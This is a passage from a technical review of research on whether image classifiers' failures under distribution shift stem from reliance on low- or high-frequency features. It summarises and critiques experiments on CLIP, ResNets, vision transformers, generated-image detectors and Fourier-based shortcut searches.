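| Hibou-L (pathology images) | 300 million | Tissue | Stable at first, then falls |
| CONCH (pathology images and text) | 307 million | Tissue | Falls sharply |

CLIP depended most on low frequencies. The first four diagonals contributed 14%, 8%, 15% and 11% of its accuracy, while the first two contributed 3% and 2.6% for DINOv3. On tissue images, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on filtered images scored 88%, compared with 82% for CONCH and 90% for Hibou-L, although it is more than ten times smaller than either.

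Şirin and colleagues conclude that large models can avoid the shortcut but need a lot of computation to do so. Size is a doubtful explanation, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ in more than their number of parameters. A network trained from scratch on filtered images can also adapt all its layers to them, whereas CLIP and CONCH had fixed weights learned from complete images and could adapt only through the added layer. Their sharp drops in performance may be due to unfamiliar input as much as to a bias towards low frequencies. These drops also don't meet the researchers' own definition of a shortcut, which requires ID accuracy to rise.

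### Evidence from other groups

No one appears to have independently replicated the texture results yet. *Deep Edge Filter* (Lee, Lee and Kwak, 2025) provides the closest support. It trains a network with a high-pass filter at one layer, which subtracts a local average from the feature maps. With the filter, a wide ResNet's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 49.6% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 90.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 26.2% to 36.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4.4 points. On a corrupted 200-class version of ImageNet, accuracy barely changed, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

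A feature map can vary slowly across an image even when the pattern it detects is fine. For example, a convolutional filter that detects fine grass responds almost evenly across a lawn. Lee and colleagues' filter removes features that are present everywhere in a picture, so it may remove fine texture as well as shading.

Gunduboina, Khan and Banerjee (2025), in *FrogDogNet*, seem to report the opposite for satellite images. Their average accuracy across image sources was highest when they kept 350 low-frequency components out of 512. However, they applied the Fourier transform to the list of 512 numbers that CLIP produces to summarise a whole image. Neighbouring numbers in that list do not correspond to neighbouring places in the image, so the result has no bearing on spatial frequency.

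*Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) starts from the common belief that information about sensors and lighting lies in the low-frequency amplitudes. It removes larger and larger boxes of low frequencies from the image itself to find how far up the spectrum this information extends.

Evidence from medicine supports a link between failures and the power spectrum, but not specifically with low frequencies. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from one hospital and tested it on collections from three other sources. They grouped the test images by the shape of their spectra, without using the labels. For fluid around the lungs, one such group had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.835 for the whole collection. (AUROC is the chance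 that the classifier scores a patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Performance on the X-rays with the most unusual spectra was worse than average in seven of nine comparisons and better in the other two. Grouping by spectral shape separated good from poor performance more clearly than grouping by distances that also reflect overall strength. Low or high frequencies could be responsible, since sharpness and sensor noise also change the spectrum's shape.

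Some medical shortcuts have little to do with shading. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes earlier work on collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed a drain and 0.770 on those that did not. A drain is a thin tube with sharp edges, so removing the lowest frequencies would leave it clearly visible.

Pathology offers a more realistic test of the texture results than artificial fog. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an evaluation of 20 pretrained pathology models across 34 medical centres, which found that the models remained sensitive to non-biological differences. Staining and scanners vary between laboratories. A change of stain mainly shifts a slide's overall colour, most of which is held in the lowest diagonals.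 If the filter works for the reason Şirin and colleagues give, a classifier trained on filtered slides from one laboratory should lose much less accuracy on slides from another.

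## The case that high-frequency features are the fragile ones

Şirin and colleagues blame average colour and broad shading for failures in fog and on new backgrounds. Older studies reach the opposite conclusion, that low frequencies carry the content that stays the same from one set of images to another, and that the fine detail a network learns later in training becomes unreliable when the images change.

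### Training on one set of frequencies and testing on another

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how CNNs could classify new photographs so well yet fail after changes too small for a person to notice. They suspected that the networks learn superficial statistics that training and test photographs share, instead of anything abstract about objects. To test this, they made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 whose images people could still recognise. One kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles, which is 377 of the 1,024 coefficients. The other deleted about a tenth of the coefficients at random, the same ones in every image. They trained a 200-layer residual network on each version and tested each network on all versions. The table gives the error rates.

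| Training images | Complete test images | Low-pass test images | Test images with random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random deletions | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

On complete images, the error rate of a network trained only on frequencies up to 11 cycles was about one percentage point higher than that of a network trained on complete images. The network trained on complete images made over four times as many errors when the higher frequencies were removed. The low frequencies therefore held nearly all the class information a network needs, but ordinary training made the network depend on the high frequencies as well. The pattern was the same on photographs of house numbers, with a much lower cut-off of 4.25 cycles. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers hardly changed the results.

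The right-hand column fits the argument less well. The low-pass network made more errors than the ordinary network when a random tenth of the coefficients was missing, probably because some of the missing coefficients were low-frequency and it had no higher frequencies to use in their place. Training on all three versions removed most of the gaps, although Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network anything more abstract. They did not train on high-pass images, so they could not compare the two bands directly.

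### Detail that people cannot see

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared the two bands by splitting CIFAR-10 test images at 12 cycles and testing a ResNet-18 on each part. In eight examples, the network classified the high-frequency part correctly, though a person sees almost nothing in it, and misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original. Such images must be fairly uncommon, since Lin and colleagues' ResNet-50 did far better on the low-frequency part than on the high-frequency part at the same cut-off.

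The examples lead to an argument that accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies its low-pass version, and people cannot see the difference between the two. Then, for that image, the network is not robust to all changes as large as the one the filter makes.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the order of learning by testing the network on low-pass versions of its training images. After one epoch, it classified about 40% of them correctly when the filter kept only frequencies up to 4 cycles. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels learned almost nothing from that band and took about 300 epochs to fit the images, compared with 100 for the network trained on the correct labels. They conjecture that networks learn low frequencies first because people chose the labels, so the link between labels and visible content holds across many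 images and gives the steepest fall in the loss.

To test how well each band generalises, they trained networks on one band alone and tested them on complete images.

| Cut-off (cycles per image) | Trained on the low part | Trained on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks classified at least 93% of their training images correctly, so both bands contained enough information to fit the labels. But the test is harder for the networks trained only on frequencies above 8 cycles, because most of the power in the test images lies in the band missing from their training data. For the networks trained on the low band, the test images add only a little detail.

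*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, which trained ResNet-18 networks on STL-10 photographs with one band from the labelled image and the other from a randomly chosen training image, so every picture had both bands. The networks again fitted the training images from either band, and those that learned from the low band generalised better. The high band can still be useful on new images, however. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely high-pass-filtered ImageNet photographs, and accuracy was still about 50%. STL-10 has far fewer labelled images than ImageNet, and networks may need more examples to separate reliable patterns in fine detail from accidental ones.

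Suppressing fine detail inside a network gives some protection against deliberate attacks but greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding to each weight the values of its eight neighbours. This raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6% under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to make it fail, gave 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on unaltered images.

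### Texture is not the same as high frequency

Many researchers connect this evidence with the finding that CNNs classify by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time.

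Texture can be low frequency, and shape can depend on high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same at every position, regardless of scale, so a picture filled with large bottles is a texture. A sharp outline needs high frequencies because an abrupt step from dark to light is a sum of waves of every frequency with their phases aligned. *Texture Bias Of CNNs Limits Few-Shot Classification Performance* (2019) nevertheless treats texture as high frequency and shape as low frequency in its main hypothesis, although a few lines earlier it gives texture as an example of a low-frequency feature.

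The shape-trained network coped better than the ordinary network with nearly every distortion, but worse with low-pass filtering. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this was because it relied on sharp edges, or because the paintings contained a lot of fine detail. Training on ordinary and repainted photographs together improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, including noise, fog and contrast changes. A simple shift towards low frequencies should have made fog and contrast changes harder to handle.

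The texture preference also depends on how researchers measure it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of making them conflict, and found that CNNs relied mostly on local shape. Models for satellite images relied more on texture, and medical models more on colour. Local shapes such as an eye or a wheel rim also contain fine detail, so a network could depend heavily on high frequencies without classifying by texture.

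### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues measured fragility at each frequency directly. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a pure wave at frequency $(i,j)$, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. For each test image $X$, they computed

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the strength of the wave and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They added the wave to each colour channel independently, recorded the network's error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. The Fourier heat map shows these error rates on a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre. On CIFAR-10, they used $v=4$ and 1,000 test images. Spread over the 1,024 pixels of a colour channel, a wave of that strength changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range.

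A normally trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a normally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet made few errors when the wave had one of the lowest frequencies and many errors at all the others. Adversarial training and Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random pixel noise to the training images, each greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When the researchers added random noise confined to the nine lowest-frequency coefficients, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained in those two ways.

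The heat map is the strongest evidence that high-frequency features are fragile, but it measures sensitivity to waves of the same strength at every frequency. Photographs have so little power at high frequencies that a wave of that strength is a far more unusual change there than at low frequencies, so any classifier that uses the high band at all will tend to look fragile. Heat maps remain a common robustness test, for example in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which studies pruned networks.

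### Robustness to noise at the expense of fog

Yin and colleagues then tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels. The last column is for AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise added | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
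| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 69% | 86% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast change | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

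Training with noise greatly improved accuracy on noisy images and also helped with Gaussian and glass blur, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on defocus and motion blur. Accuracy fell by 18 points in fog and by 25 under contrast changes. Putting a low-pass filter in front of the network, which leaves it only the low frequencies, had a similar effect. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur but fell from 90% to 82% in fog.

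This trade-off supports, but also limits, the view that high-frequency features are fragile. Training with noise made the network depend less on fine detail, but also made it more vulnerable to corruptions that change low frequencies. It gained about 25 points on average over the three kinds of noise and lost about 22 over fog and contrast. Robustness therefore depends on which frequencies a corruption alters, and the average score depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. The average on CIFAR-10-C rises because the benchmark contains many more corruptions of fine detail than of broad shading.

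The choice of summary score can reverse the ranking. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it worsened the mean corruption error, which compares each network's errors with those of the normally trained one. The error rate in fog rose from 10% to 27%, and this near-tripling weighs heavily in a relative measure.

On ImageNet, some of Yin and colleagues' figures fit the opposing account. They trained a ResNet-50 with a filter on its input that removes only 447 of more than 50,000 Fourier coefficients, those for patterns that are constant across the image, down it, or both. These include the average colour. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% in fog and from 44% to 49% under contrast changes, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by about one point. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy on both corruptions. The gain on ImageNet resembles what Şirin and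 colleagues later found with texture images.

Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies also does not necessarily protect a network from that corruption. Yin and colleagues built "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the changes that fog makes. Networks trained on it became more robust to low-frequency waves, but their accuracy on the benchmark's actual fog corruption fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest setting and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies. Fog also differs from noise in its phases and in lowering contrast, and a power spectrum does not describe either difference.

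AutoAugment shows that the trade-off is not inevitable. Networks trained with it were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including noise, fog and contrast, even without its brightness and contrast transformations. More recent attempts to shift networks towards one band have had mixed results. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained a CNN to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy. Accuracy over all corruptions rose by only 0.27%, and accuracy on noise fell by 1.91%, although noise is where a low-frequency preference should help most. *FastDINOv2* (2025) reports that training a model on low-frequency images before complete ones made it more robust to fog, frost, brightness and contrast changes, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions.

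Deliberate attacks can also exploit low frequencies. The perturbations that fooled the normally trained network had more high-frequency content than photographs do, which fits Ortega Caro and colleagues' argument about small filters. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network had a spectrum much like a photograph's. Yin and colleagues therefore expect defences that only remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, to fail against an attacker who searches the low ones.

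### Detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images are a natural test case, because many generators leave traces in fine detail. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on celebrity photographs and on faces from ProGAN, an early image generator. They then tested the detectors on faces from another generator, StyleGAN, and on ProGAN faces altered by compression, noise or an adversarial attack. The spectra of real and generated faces differed mostly above a tenth of the frequency range, or about 9 cycles on the 128-pixel images.

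Liu and colleagues tracked a small CNN during training and found that its accuracy on unfamiliar fakes improved until about epoch 6, then fell markedly. They conclude that the detector had begun to fit high-frequency detail peculiar to ProGAN. However, they did not measure which frequencies it used at each epoch. They inferred this from the frequency principle, which Xu and colleagues defined for the network's response, not for image frequency. A detector that memorised ProGAN's peculiarities at any frequency would produce the same accuracy curve.

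In their other experiment, they manipulated frequency directly by training and testing four networks only on low-pass images. As the filter removed more detail, accuracy on familiar fakes fell, but accuracy on unfamiliar generators and altered images rose clearly for ResNet-18 and Xception. DenseNet and EfficientNet did not show such a clear gain. Reliance on high frequencies is therefore a plausible cause of failure for some detectors, but it has not been established as a cause for all of them.

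Other work also finds that the traces are unstable. According to *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026), detectors based on low-level traces work within the family of generators they trained on but not reliably beyond it. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) found that the repeated compression and processing of pictures shared online gradually erase the traces. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that detectors respond to traces an autoencoder leaves across the whole picture, including a loss of fine camera noise, rather than to the generated content. Zhou (2026), in *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection*, attributes poor generalisation partly to frequency shortcuts and hides some frequency bands during training to discourage these shortcuts.

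The detectors do not all fail for the same reason, though. Şirin and colleagues' detector of Midjourney pictures did better on an unfamiliar generator without the lowest frequencies, whereas a low-pass filter removes the high ones. A detector could rely on average colour as well as fine traces, and either may differ in the next generator.

### Classifiers trained on generated images

Classifiers trained on generated images also do worse on real photographs. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained a ResNet-50 on images from thirteen text-to-image models and tested it on real photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. Training on real photographs gave 73.0% accuracy. When the prompts were only class names, training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) gave 45.5%, and training on images from Qwen-Image (2025) gave 9.9%.

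When the experiment was repeated with filtered images, the shortfall was larger in the high band than in the low one. The paper's text reverses the cut-offs, describing the high-pass images as those that keep the lowest fifth of the range. Detailed captions improved the low band considerably but barely helped the high band. A classifier restricted to 9×9-pixel patches also had a much larger shortfall than one given only depth maps, which contain shape without texture.

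The clearest evidence comes from a control with no generated content. Many text-to-image models create a picture in compressed form and use an autoencoder to turn it into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through three of these autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results, and tested the classifiers on unaltered photographs.

| Training images | All frequencies | High band only | Low band only |
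|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The photographs, labels and variety were the same throughout, so the autoencoder must have damaged the fine detail, lowering accuracy by about 14 points in the high band and under two in the low band. But classifiers that saw all frequencies lost only about three points, so the damage explains little of the fall from 73% to 45.5%, let alone to 9.9%. Adamkiewicz and colleagues identify another cause: newer models produce pictures that cluster around a narrow range of typical examples, so a classifier never learns how much real objects vary.

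### Errors on ordinary photographs

Fine detail can also mislead a network without any distribution shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Only the normal network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. Zhang and colleagues call these 2,140 photographs "jammed" because they theorise that fine patterns actively push the normal network towards a wrong answer.

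They then low-pass-filtered the photographs and retested the normal network. On the 5,002 photographs that only this network had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% with a cut-off of 30 cycles. On the jammed photographs, accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% with a cut-off of 50 cycles. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar in object detection, where a trained network detected some objects better in the low-pass versions of 1,684 images.

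The recovery is less impressive than it looks because the researchers selected the jammed photographs for being ones the network got wrong, so any alteration that changes its answers can only raise its score on them. Cropping 2% from the edges and enlarging the rest, which barely affects the frequency content, took 738 photographs out of the jammed group and brought 873 others in. Filtering is also a poor remedy overall. At 50 cycles it recovered about 680 jammed photographs but made the network misclassify about 4,900 of the 33,071 that both networks had classified correctly.

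In another test, high-frequency patterns misled the network only in combination with the low frequencies of the photograph they came from. When Zhang and colleagues combined the frequencies above 50 cycles from jammed photographs with the low frequencies of photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the wrong answer carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The features that failed spanned both bands, so describing them as "fragile high-frequency features" is an oversimplification.

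### Backgrounds, drawings and unfamiliar objects

The evidence that fine detail is fragile is strongest for noise, some kinds of blur and changes of image generator, all of which alter fine detail directly. A dog photographed on a beach instead of on grass still has sharp fur, and none of these experiments tests whether the fine detail of the fur would mislead a network there. One could test this by training one network on complete photographs from several NICO++ backgrounds and another on low-pass versions, then comparing how much accuracy each loses on a new background.

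Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs recognised black silhouettes much less well than people did, and did even worse on line drawings of edges. Edge drawings keep the fine contours of an object but remove its shading, colour and texture, so the failure can't be attributed to one frequency band. They also caution that such pictures differ greatly from anything in the training set.

The instability of fine detail may help networks detect images unlike those they trained on. *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection* (2026) reports that middle and high frequencies produced larger differences between familiar and unfamiliar images in the networks' features than low frequencies did. Adding an input channel containing only fine detail made unfamiliar images easier to detect, most clearly on CIFAR-100 and when the images differed in their local statistics.

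## Whether frequency reliance explains failures across models

Explanations based on low frequencies and those based on high frequencies share the assumption that a network fails on shifted images because it depends on a frequency band that the shift alters. If so, knowing which frequencies a network relies on should help predict where it fails. Researchers have tested this prediction class by class within single networks, across dozens of networks with the same architecture, and by training networks to depend on a chosen band.

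### Finding the frequencies that identify a class

The class-by-class work started with ImageNet-10, the ten-class set in which networks recognised zebras and hummingbirds early in training. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* measured how much a trained network's loss on the images of one class rose when a single frequency was removed from all colour channels. It repeated this for every frequency, ranked the frequencies by the increase in loss, and kept the top 5% as the class's "dominant frequency map".

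Next, they filtered the test images of all ten classes with the map of one class. They then calculated the true positive rate (the share of that class's images that the network still recognises) and the false positive rate (the share of images from the other nine classes that it assigns to that class). They counted a class as having a frequency shortcut if both rates were high.

When images were filtered with the zebra map, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. The two rates were 54% and 19% for container ships, and 80% and 4% for Siamese cats. The cats best fit the plain meaning of a frequency shortcut, since a few frequencies were enough to recognise them and rarely led the model to mistake other images for cats. The researchers' criterion also requires many false positives, so the zebras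 and ships meet it and the cats do not.

The network appears to use stripes as a shortcut for recognizing zebras. It classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence. Its confidence in the zebra label was 2% for a horse and 97% for a blend of 60% horse and 40% zebra-patterned clothes.

Larger networks and data augmentation mostly moved the shortcuts to other classes. ResNet-50 recognised only 16% of zebras from their map, but it recognised 54% of airliners, up from 8% for ResNet-18. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image, cut ResNet-18's rate for zebras to 16% and raised its rate for container ships to 88%. A vision transformer recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships in images filtered with maps computed for a ResNet-18. The frequencies that suffice for a class therefore depend at least partly on the images.

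A high true positive rate can be misleading in this kind of test. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs repainted in random styles recognised 98% of Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies, but it also labelled 55% of all other images as Siamese cats. Images with so few frequencies are unlike anything in the training set, and a network may give them the same label whatever they show. The true positive rate for that class is then high largely because the network overuses the label.

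### A search that can handle ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow, and it can miss frequencies that matter only together. If two frequencies carry the same information about a class, removing either one barely changes the loss, so both rank low. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio therefore searched for sets of frequencies.

For 224×224 images, the search first divides the spectrum into large patches, 56 coefficients wide. It draws 500 random sets, each containing 60% of the patches, and runs training images containing only those frequencies through the network. Each run gives a loss for all 1,000 classes at once, which saves most of the time. For each class, the search keeps the sets with the lowest loss, divides them into smaller patches, and again draws random sets of 60%. After six stages, the patches are 2 coefficients wide,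 and a set holds $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum.

The search took 220 hours for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The researchers estimate that the older method would have taken 8,500 hours if its running time grew in proportion to the number of classes. On ImageNet-10, the new search found six classes in which a ResNet-18 could recognise at least 60% of the images from about 5% of the frequencies, whereas the older method had found only two. For oxen, the model recognised 90% of the images with the frequencies from the new search and 2% with those from the old one.

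The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes each network could recognise from about 5% of the frequencies. CCT is a compact transformer whose first layers are convolutions, and ViT-B is a standard vision transformer.

| Network | More than 10% of images recognised | More than 50% | More than 70% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
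| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 3 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 1 |

Both CNNs and transformers have classes with frequency shortcuts, but how common these classes are depends on the threshold and on how much of the spectrum remains. With about 22% of the frequencies, ResNet-50 recognised more than half the images in each of 782 classes. Images filtered this way look almost normal, so few people would call that a shortcut.

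"Window screen" was the only class in which ResNet-18 recognised more than 90% of the filtered images. It recognised 94% of them, compared with 66% of the complete images. Filtering a picture down to a few frequencies leaves mostly stripes and grids, so the filter may make many pictures look like window screens. Checking the false positive rate would show whether this happens, but the ImageNet analysis sorts classes only by true positive rate.

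The network responds to a spatial pattern that several sets of frequencies can produce, so a shortcut is also not a fixed list of frequencies. When the researchers ran the search five times on CIFAR-10, it picked out different frequencies each time, but the filtered images for a given class showed similar stripes in varying orientations.

### Shortcut classes on shifted images

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio then compared ImageNet classes that had a frequency shortcut with classes that did not. Shortcut classes had higher average accuracy on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. They had lower accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions. The two groups had similar accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

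The researchers attribute this to texture, since most of the shortcuts they examined corresponded to textures. Fog or noise leaves textures largely in place, but an embroidery or a pencil sketch does not. This explanation is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, because the shortcuts concern only some classes.

Shortcut classes were also easier on ordinary photographs, which alone could explain their advantage on ImageNet-C. Their poor results on renditions are better evidence that shortcuts affect accuracy, since a class that is easy for other reasons should stay fairly easy in that form. Comparing networks gives little reason to think that frequency shortcuts cause failure in general. CCT had the most shortcut classes of the four networks, yet it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50. The two scored almost the same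 on ordinary photographs (80.6% and 80.1%). The researchers suggest that a shortcut does little harm if the network also learns other features.

The earlier study ran a smaller test on renditions, using a purpose-built dataset called ImageNet-SCT. It has ten classes of 70 images each, in styles such as cartoon, sculpture and sketch. Each class is related to one in ImageNet-10. For example, fishing vessels replace container ships because their texture is similar, and horses replace zebras because they have the same shape without the stripes. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 37% of the images overall, 43% of the fishing vessels and 3% of the horses.

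The horse result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the test counts "zebra" as the right answer for a horse. ImageNet-10 also has an ox class, and "ox" is not obviously a worse answer for a horse without stripes.

The filtered versions of ImageNet-SCT raise the same doubt as the window screens. A ResNet-18 gave the expected answer, "Siamese cat", for 27% of the unfiltered tabby-cat images and 89% of those filtered to keep only the Siamese-cat frequencies. For tree frogs, the rate of expected answers rose from 40% to 87%. Removing about 95% of the frequencies cannot add information about cats or frogs, so the filter probably makes these answers more likely for images in general.

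### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

If frequency reliance explains failures, networks that rely more on the wrong band should do worse on shifted images. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training method. The methods included data augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive learning and training on repainted images. Earlier comparisons had mixed architectures, so differences that seemed to come from frequency reliance could have come from architecture.

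They measured low-frequency bias as a network's accuracy on low-pass images divided by its accuracy on complete images, averaged over filters that kept the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum. They measured high-frequency bias in the same way with high-pass filters. They also measured shape bias, the share of answers that follow shape when shape and texture conflict, and the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise most harms recognition. The critical band is about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide in people and wider in networks.

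They used rank correlation to compare these measures with performance on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, corrupted or naturally difficult photographs, renditions and sketches, and adversarial attacks. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

No bias predicted performance on all four groups. Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias correlated clearly only with adversarial robustness. In the networks without adversarial training, it correlated moderately with performance on every group except ordinary photographs, though networks with similar bias often had very different accuracy. High-frequency bias correlated negatively with adversarial robustness and positively, at moderate to strong levels, with performance on every other group.

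Neither explanation of failures under distribution shift fits these results easily. The networks that used high-frequency features most tended to do better on corrupted images and sketches, although they should have done worst if those features were the main weakness. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a strong low-frequency bias did slightly better, contrary to what we would expect if low-frequency features caused the failures.

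The positive correlation for high frequencies is weaker than it looks, however. Performance rose steeply as networks began to recognise some images from the high band, then levelled off or fell. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of images from that band alone. Gavrikov and Keuper also caution that frequency shortcuts common to several test sets could produce the correlation, although they think this unlikely because the test sets differ so much.

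The other measures did not predict accuracy any better. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks with a narrower critical band tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted photographs, but with many exceptions, and the centre of the band did not predict accuracy. A stronger shape bias also did not always come with a stronger low-frequency bias. The network trained only on repainted images had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the standard ResNet-50, but its low-frequency bias was lower (0.56 compared with 0.63).

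Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlated strongly (0.79) with average performance on most of the other tests. So a training method that makes a network more accurate overall will tend to raise its scores on shifted images, regardless of how it affects the network's use of frequencies.

These measurements are also too coarse to test Şirin and colleagues' account. If the percentages refer to the frequency range, the narrowest low-pass filter keeps patterns of up to about 11 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Şirin and colleagues got their gains by removing average colour and the broadest shading. This test would barely distinguish a network that relied on those from one that relied on patterns of 8 cycles.

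### Changing the bias of one network

Chang and colleagues varied the low-frequency preference of individual CLIP models whose sensitivity they had measured. They replaced the ReLU activation with a smoother version, where a parameter β sets the smoothness and β = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50 model. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set, and the adversarial attack uses the network's gradients.

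| β | Low-band sensitivity divided by high-band | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Fog | Contrast change | Shot noise | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 38.6% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 91.2% | 35.2% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 38.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 91.4% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

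Models with a stronger preference for low frequencies were slightly more accurate on new photographs. On iWildCam, a set of automatic-camera wildlife photographs, a milder preference (β = 0.9) worked best. The F1 score on unfamiliar locations changed by less than a point for the ResNet-50 and rose from 27.5 to 30.9 for the ResNet-101. Chang and colleagues conclude that the best degree of bias depends on the task.

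The corruption results conflict with the idea that a network fails when a corruption changes the frequencies it relies on. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies, yet accuracy on both rose as the network came to rely more on low frequencies. Shot noise matters mostly at high frequencies, yet accuracy on it fell by 12 points at β = 0.7. This is the reverse of the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found with noise augmentation.

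The adversarial results conflict with Gavrikov and Keuper's, since here the networks with more low-frequency preference were easier to attack. This may be because a smoother activation also gives the attacker more useful gradients. Changing β affects more than frequency preference, so none of the columns isolates the effect of that preference alone.

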